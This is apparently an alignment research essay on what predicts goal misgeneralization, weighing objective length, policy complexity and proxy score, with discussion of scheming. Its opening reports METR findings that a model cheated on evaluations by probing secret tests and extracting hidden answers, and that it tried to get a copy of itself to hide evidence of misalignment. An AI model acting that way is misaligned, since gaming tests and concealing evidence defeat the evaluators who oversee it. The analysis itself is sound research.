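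In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests METR would use to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

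The estimate depends enormously on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts 20 eight-hour tasks, solves eight honestly, cheats on eight and fails four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the eight cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first method puts its time horizon below eight hours, and the other two put it above eight hours. METR does not regard any of its three estimates as a robust measurement of the model's ability.

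The CoinRun agents scored badly in the new levels because they were pursuing the wrong goal, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol could pass by cheating, without doing what the tests were meant to check. A rule such as "the program passes the hidden tests" is short and easy to apply, but it doesn't fully capture what the evaluator wants, and it is useful only if passing requires doing the task.

The model could have cheated because it acquired a goal of scoring well, which would lead it to look for any method that raised its score, including ones it had never used before. The cheating could also come from learned behavior, such as a habit of searching for test files whenever it gets a programming task. Either would produce the attempts that METR observed. The model may also have sometimes misunderstood what a task allowed, and METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models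 cheat.

METR also mentions incidents, reported to it by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. This fits a goal of scoring well, because a model loses credit for cheating that evaluators detect. But training that penalized only the cheating developers noticed could also have taught the model to hide cheating, without giving it a general desire for a high score. METR did not try to distinguish these explanations, and says its testing focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment.

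An experiment like the one with the permeable wall could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give the model programming tasks in which the test files no longer affect the score, and tell it so, while leaving an unrelated, forbidden way to raise the score. A model with a habit of searching for test files would keep searching for them, while a model pursuing a high score would ignore them and try the new method. The June results are good evidence that the model cheats, but until someone runs such a test, they are only weak evidence about why.

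### Varying the length of the objective and the complexity of the policy separately

None of these experiments varies the length of the objective's statement and the complexity of the policy independently, then measures which goal the model acquired. The summarization experiments come closest, but they measure performance instead of the acquired goal. An experiment in a simple game could vary length and complexity independently and measure the goal.

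Suppose each level contains several colored tokens, always including a red one, and ends when the agent touches any of them. Under a short reward, the red token earns one point and the others earn nothing. Under a long reward, red earns 256 points and each of 1,000 other colors earns a score from 0 to 255, with no pattern to the scores. The long reward takes about 8,000 more bits to state, but the best policy is the same under both because red is always available and worth the most. Without changing either reward, the experimenter could make the best policy more complex by replacing an open room with a maze full of locked doors.

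This gives four combinations of a short or long reward with a simple or complex policy. In training, the red token could usually be in the same corner, which would make the corner a proxy for the token. The experimenter would then move the token and count how often agents from each group still went to the token. If the length of the objective matters, agents trained on the long reward should fail more often in both the room and the maze. If the complexity of the policy matters, agents trained in the maze should fail more often under both rewards.

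The new levels would still have to contain a red token. Without one, an agent trained on the long reward would need to know the scores of the other colors, which it would have had little reason to learn while red was always available. Its failure would then reflect what the training levels had taught it rather than how hard the objective is to instill.

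## Which complexity should predict alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty concerns *failures of goal*, in which an agent competently pursues something other than the objective, rather than *failures of skill*, in which an agent pursues the objective badly. For example, a new courier who wants every parcel to arrive quickly but gets lost in an unfamiliar city shows a failure of skill. It is a failure of goal if a courier knows every street but has come to like the ring road, and takes it even when there are roadworks.

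Policy complexity directly affects skill. A longer policy takes more learning and memory, and an agent can't use a policy that takes too long to compute. Policy complexity also affects goals indirectly, because when the best policy is hard to work out, an agent pursuing an easily computed proxy can outscore one pursuing the objective itself, so training favors the proxy.

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in item 21 of *AGI Ruin* to explain why he expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than alignment does. Questions about what the world is like have roughly one right answer. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions and scores worse, so gradient descent corrects it. He describes this as "reality hits back". Nothing similar corrects a goal that produces good behavior in every training case and bad behavior elsewhere, and the number of such goals is unlimited.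 In item 22, he adds that alignment lacks the simple core that general intelligence has.

Neither item depends on the length of the goal. A planner can serve many goals, just as the loop that tries every policy has the same length for every objective. Training that rewards good results will improve the planner whichever goal it serves. If Yudkowsky is right, any goal, however short or long its definition, is at risk whenever a different goal fits the training cases equally well.

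Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, denies that alignment has any separate tendency to fail in new situations. In his example, developers want an AI that cares about bananas, but they get one that cares about fruit in general and only pretended to prefer bananas. The AI never had a concern for bananas that could break down later. If training had given it a real one early on, Turner would expect the AI to protect that concern during later training, since losing it would mean fewer bananas. He considers this argument reasonable but not airtight. The argument doesn't settle which goal an AI acquires in the first place.

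### Four candidate predictors

Statement length and policy complexity, with or without a charge for computing time, might each predict a failure of goal. So might two quantities that depend on the learner and its training:

- *Conditional length* is the number of bits it takes to specify the objective to a learner that can use the concepts it already has.
- *Proxy score* is how well the best cheap proxy does in training, compared with the objective itself. A proxy is cheap if the learner needs few bits to specify it and little computation to pursue it.

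A simple model shows how conditional length and proxy score interact. Suppose training halves the odds of a candidate goal for each extra bit needed to specify it, and halves them again for each training case in which the goal leads to an act that training marks as wrong. Then

log₂(odds of the intended goal against the proxy) = (proxy's errors − intended goal's errors) − (extra bits the intended goal needs).

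If the intended goal takes 50 more bits to specify than the proxy and makes no errors, it becomes more probable than the proxy once the proxy has failed more than 50 times. If the proxy never fails in training, the odds stay at 2^50 to 1 against the intended goal, however long training continues.

Real training is less tidy. The agents that learned to look for cheese in the corner of a maze kept relying on location even when it was an imperfect guide. When two goals fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns also depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a model that learns to sort objects into two classes that differ in both color and shape. When the shapes swap colors, the model always sorts by color, although either rule would have worked equally well in training. As with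 the yellow gem and the red line, no one could have predicted the result from statement length.

### Four test cases

In a game version of the bit-counting problem, an agent fills a row of *n* places by pressing one of two keys. The left key writes a 0, the right key writes a 1, and the agent scores a point for each 1 in the row. The objective and the best policy are both short, and the policy takes very little time to compute. Statement length and policy complexity therefore predict that the agent will learn to want ones. But an agent that merely likes pressing the right key also gets the top score. If someone swaps the keys, that agent fills the row with zeros, a risk that only the proxy score indicates.

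In chess, the objective and the best policy both have short descriptions, but the policy takes far too long to compute. The running time correctly predicts that programs will play imperfectly, which is a failure of skill. Chess programs provide little evidence about failures of goal, because programmers usually give them the winning condition. The program checks for checkmate as it searches through possible moves, so it doesn't have to learn winning as a goal.

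Researchers could test this by training a network only on wins and losses, without a search or a built-in test for checkmate. They could look for positions where winning conflicts with a proxy, such as capturing pieces. A network with a crude preference for captures would lose games in training, because an opponent can give up a queen to set up a checkmate. The proxy score therefore predicts that this preference wouldn't last, although a subtler proxy might.

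Suppose the courier company wants drivers to deliver every parcel except those with 1,000 particular serial numbers, and none of those parcels appears in training. If each number takes 30 bits, the exceptions add about 30,000 bits to both the objective and the complete policy. Statement length and policy complexity correctly predict failure, because the driver cannot learn the numbers. Proxy score also predicts failure, since a driver who delivers everything scores perfectly in training.

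The predictors give different answers if the 1,000 parcels are those on a public recall list that the driver has read. "Except recalled parcels" then specifies the exception, but the driver's training still provides no reason to leave a recalled parcel in the van. The predictors also give different answers if the parcels turn up every week and the company penalizes drivers for delivering them. The objective is as long as before, but a driver who encounters each parcel can now learn the whole list. Statement length matters here because it determines how much the driver has to learn from training, but not whether training supplies that information.

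The last case is human values. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the usual inference from description length to alignment difficulty. It describes the things people want AIs to want as "complicated in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense". It adds that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if an AI that optimized for human values were barely more complex than one that maximized diamonds.

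How long a statement of human values would be depends on what it has to include. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the reward circuitry people are born with would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal kind of program, but that describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. A program could in principle work out the adult's desires by simulating how the circuitry develops, so

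K(adult's desires) ≤ K(reward circuitry and learning rules) + K(experience) + constant.

Much of the length of a description of human values can come from people's surroundings, just as a short objective can lead to a long policy. *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* attributes a related view to Quintin Pope, that human values only seem complex because they result from bargaining among relatively simple circuits in the brain. Even if that is right, an AI with the same circuits but without a human childhood might end up with different values, so developers can't rely on a description of the circuits alone.

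Human approval is a proxy that can also outscore human values in training. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings, and in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that human raters make systematic, predictable errors. Suppose raters misjudge 500 cases out of 10,000. A system that pursues approval gives the answer raters prefer every time, while a system that pursues what is actually good loses credit in those 500 cases. In the simple model, this shifts the odds by 500 bits in favor of approval. The length of the goals would matter only if approval took at least 500 more bits to specify than what is actually good.

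| Predictor | Bit-counting | Chess | Exceptions absent from training | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement length | Short | Short | Long | Probably long |
| Policy complexity, ignoring time | Short | Short | Long | Unknown, presumably very long |
| Time to compute the best policy | Short | Out of reach by known methods | Short | Unknown |
| Conditional length | Short | Short | Long, unless the learner knows the list | Depends on the learner |
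| Best cheap proxy's score in training | Perfect | Poor, if the proxy is capturing pieces | Perfect | Can be higher than the intended goal's |

### Goals that a learner can already represent

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates how much a goal's simplicity might matter in training. A *scheming* AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate scheming, including very simple ones, so a training process that favors simple goals might favor schemers. Carlsmith starts from a toy analysis that divides a model into a picture of the world, a planning procedure and a goal, and assumes that schemers differ from other models only in the goal.

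He first puts an upper limit on how many parameters a complex concept takes. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer can't save even this many, because it has to understand honesty to behave as its trainers want.

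The remaining parameters are those needed to direct the model toward a concept it already has. If the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the label takes 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but he doubts that someone who has learned both concepts needs meaningfully more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

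If a language model has a good concept of human values, the conditional length of those values could therefore be a few dozen bits, however long a full statement of them would be. One commenter on Soares's post likewise suggested that complexity probably depends on the learning process, and that human values must be easy for at least one kind of learner to form, since people have them. But a model can know a lot about what people value without having a single concept that gives the right answer in every new situation. The 50-bit estimate applies only if the model has such a concept.

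Carlsmith himself doubts that much can be concluded from the toy analysis. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), he warns that a model's goals may be mixed up with the rest of its thinking. He imagines two equally able people applying for a job on a factory farm. Fred loves the work and doesn't care about animals. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who plans to donate his wages. Bob would probably do the job less well despite his best efforts, because he would handle the animals less roughly and be distracted by horror. If AI systems resemble Bob, giving one a new goal means changing many of its habits and patterns of attention, which could take far more than 50 parameters. A goal that calls for more varied behavior might need more of these changes, in which case policy complexity would matter again.

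Carlsmith also considers what would happen if training strongly favored the simplest goal and nothing else about the training history mattered. A system trained only to collect gold coins might then want to maximize hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal. He is skeptical and notes that this kind of prediction fits human evolution especially badly, because human goals are obviously connected to reproduction.

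*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes the human brain as pursuing a proxy for fitness that varies between individuals and is far more complex than any simple function. If so, selection instilled a long goal when a short one was available, which is evidence against using the length of a goal's description to predict whether an agent will acquire it. The evidence is limited because selection could build the long goal in parts, adding a taste for sugar separately from a taste for company. Each taste may have been easy to evolve even though the full list is long.

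### Changing one thing at a time

Thought experiments can separate the predictors more cleanly than these cases do. The first simplifies the environment. An animal lives in a pool where the temperature, current and food supply never change, and its best behavior is always to open its mouth when water touches it. The objective is still inclusive fitness, but the best policy is a single reflex.

Selection would give this animal the reflex without any desire for descendants. The desire would be useless without a brain that could work out how to satisfy it, and that brain would use energy to produce the same behavior as the reflex. If the water later became poisonous, the animal would keep opening its mouth. In the simpler environment, the animal no longer fails for lack of skill, but it is no closer to pursuing fitness.

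A more varied environment makes a single reflex fail more often, which favors an agent with a more accurate goal, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. But it also makes the effects of each act on fitness harder to work out, which favors substitute goals such as a taste for food. We can't tell from the complexity of the best policy which effect will be larger.

Next, suppose the environment stays the same but the objective gains an arbitrary exception, so that offspring conceived on any of 1,000 dates, chosen at random from a million days, don't count. Each date takes about 20 bits to specify, so the exception adds about 20,000 bits to the 2,400-bit definition and makes the objective about nine times as long. But the exception applies on only one day in 1,000, and no animal could sense which days those were, so selection would produce much the same tastes for food, sex and company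 as before.

A much shorter exception could have a larger effect. If offspring born in winter did not count toward fitness, selection would favor animals that mated only at certain times of year, and they could easily use day length as a cue. The effect of an exception on behavior therefore depends on how often it changes the score and whether the animal can detect when it applies.

Selection had already failed to instill fitness, so we can't learn from this experiment how an exception affects a goal that training would otherwise instill. Yudkowsky gives an example closer to that case in item 24 of *AGI Ruin*. He imagines a system that has learned general arithmetic from many problems, and a developer who then tries to teach it one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. He expects the lesson to fail on problems far from the training examples. He uses this as an analogy for teaching an AI to accept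 being shut down, which he thinks conflicts with the core of general intelligence. The exception is only a few characters long, so if he is right, the difficulty comes from its conflict with the rest of what the system has learned. He reports no experiment that tests this prediction.

The final case keeps the environment and the objective fixed but changes what the agent knows. Suppose every early human could read the definition of inclusive fitness and wore a bracelet that displayed their current score accurately. The conditional length of the objective would be very small, because anyone could refer to it as "the quantity in the definition". But the displayed number would be a new proxy. Someone who wanted a high number would behave like someone who wanted descendants until they discovered how to change the display.

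Yudkowsky would expect trouble here, because he argues in item 19 that there is no known way to use rewards and sensory inputs to direct a system toward particular things in the world rather than toward the inputs and rewards themselves. Turner replies that a reward strengthens the kinds of thinking that led to it and need not become the thing an agent wants. He points out that nobody knows how to make an agent care about its reward signal either. On his view, people with bracelets might keep wanting food and company, and glance at the number now and then. They could learn from the formula what the score measured, but the formula would not determine which of these goals they acquired.

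### Recovering a goal from behavior

Whether or not simplicity predicts the goal an agent will acquire, it is not enough to identify the goal an agent already has, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat an agent's policy as the output of a *planner*, which turns a reward function representing what the agent wants into actions and includes any biases. The observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation and looks for the simplest combination of planner and reward that explains it.

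Consider the driver who always takes the ring road. An observer could explain this as a desire for fast deliveries together with some false beliefs about the traffic. But at least three strange explanations fit equally well:

- The driver wants nothing, and the planner produces this driving whatever the reward is.
- The driver gets a reward for each act in the policy, and the planner always chooses the act with the highest immediate reward.
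- The driver gets a penalty for each act in the policy, and the planner always chooses the act with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof uses description lengths. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can run one on the other to get the policy, so

K(policy) ≤ K(planner and reward) + constant.

We can also build each strange explanation by adding a few instructions to the policy, so

K(strange explanation) ≤ K(policy) + constant.

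These inequalities imply that the true explanation can be shorter than the strange ones by at most a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing both the reward and the planner hardly changes an explanation's length. Describing a driver who wants fast deliveries and is good at making them takes about as long as describing one who wants slow deliveries and is equally bad at making those. They sketch an argument that penalizing computing time doesn't solve the problem.

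Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that a reasonable explanation of human behavior is longer than the strange ones. It would have to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. They argue for this but don't prove it.

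Ng and Russell's claim that a reward is more succinct than a policy can still be true, because the reward alone may be much shorter than the policy even though the reward and the planner together can't be. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also assumes a programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly, and an observer who relies only on behavior and a preference for simplicity. They conclude that people who interpret one another's behavior must share further assumptions about what people want and how they reason.

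These assumptions also matter for experiments on trained systems. When CoinRun agents ran through a permeable wall, researchers inferred that the agents weren't trying to reach it. That inference assumes the agents were competent enough to stop at the wall if reaching it had been their goal. Without any such assumption, a test in a new situation only shows what the policy does there.

Looking inside an agent can provide other evidence. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call is the same either way, but the steps that led to it are different. An observer who could read those steps, and knew what each one represented, could tell which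 she wanted.

### Fitness as an ordinary target

The main objection to the argument from natural selection comes from the bound on policy complexity. Suppose, for illustration, that an environment takes a billion bits to describe, inclusive fitness takes 2,400 and human values take 10 million. The upper limits on the complexity of the best policy for each objective then differ by only 1%, because the environment accounts for nearly all the bits.

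Upper limits don't show that the policies have similar lengths, since a driver who only has to save fuel can stay parked in any city. But achieving goals that require large and lasting changes to the world, such as having many descendants or building a thousand stone towers, takes much of the same knowledge about food, weather, materials and other people. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources. The policy for maximizing fitness is probably not unusually simple compared with the policies for other ambitious goals.

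If alignment difficulty depends on policy complexity, then fitness was an ordinary target for selection, because it is simple only in the sense that it can be stated briefly. The argument would then be using one measure of simplicity to call fitness an easy target and another to explain why complex targets are hard. Selection would still have failed, but developers could no longer conclude from this that they face a much harder version of the same task.

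A defender can accept all of this and reply that human values take longer to state than fitness and require a policy at least as complex, since an AI that served them would have to deal with the same world. If so, human values are no easier than fitness by either measure, and selection's failure is still evidence that AI training will fail. Soares argued that human values are trickier to transmit because they are more complex, but this reply depends only on the weaker premise that they are not simpler.

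The defender also has a better argument for statement length. If an agent already has a full description of its environment, the length of the goal's statement roughly limits how many more bits it takes to specify the best policy. These extra bits are specific to the goal, while any capable agent in that environment could use the description. By this count, human values need many more goal-specific bits than fitness does.

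But a learner that already has the relevant concepts doesn't need to get all those bits from training. Carlsmith estimates that a language model with a suitable concept of human values might need only a few dozen more bits to pursue them. Ancestral humans had no concept of genes, so selection would have had to supply that concept as well as the goal. Fitness may therefore have taken more bits to specify than human values would for a language model, even though fitness has a shorter definition.

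Turner gives another reason why selection was poorly suited to instilling fitness as a goal. He argues that genes can't directly attach a reward to learned concepts such as death and family, because these don't form at predictable places in the brain. Genes can respond to signals from fixed places, such as the pattern a cute face produces in the eye. Turner has become less confident in this argument, and in 2024 he put the chance that genes do have access to several interesting mental events at about 30%. Developers face a similar problem, since they usually can't tell before training where a network will store a concept. But they can examine the network afterwards and retrain it, and Sotala argues that they can keep rewarding the same thing throughout.

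Like Pope, Turner would rather learn from how rewards shape a person's values during a lifetime, a process that has happened billions of times. This comparison doesn't show that a chosen objective is easy to instill, because he thinks the values people acquire also differ from what their reward circuitry scores.

The reply defending the argument therefore works only if alignment difficulty rises with one of the two complexities and selection resembles AI training in other relevant ways. The agent that likes the right-hand key shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the objective and the best policy are as simple as possible. So proxy score is a better predictor of difficulty than either complexity, provided we also consider what the learner can already represent and which patterns it learns most easily.

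By proxy score, human values are in one respect a harder target than fitness. Selection acted on how many copies of a gene survived, so a proxy could not get credit for descendants that didn't exist, but a system trained on human ratings can get credit for answers that only look good. However, developers can add training cases in which a proxy fails. In the simple model, where each failure counts for one bit, 51 such cases would outweigh a 50-bit difference in length. Developers can do this only for proxies they have thought of, and in cases where they can recognize the right answer.
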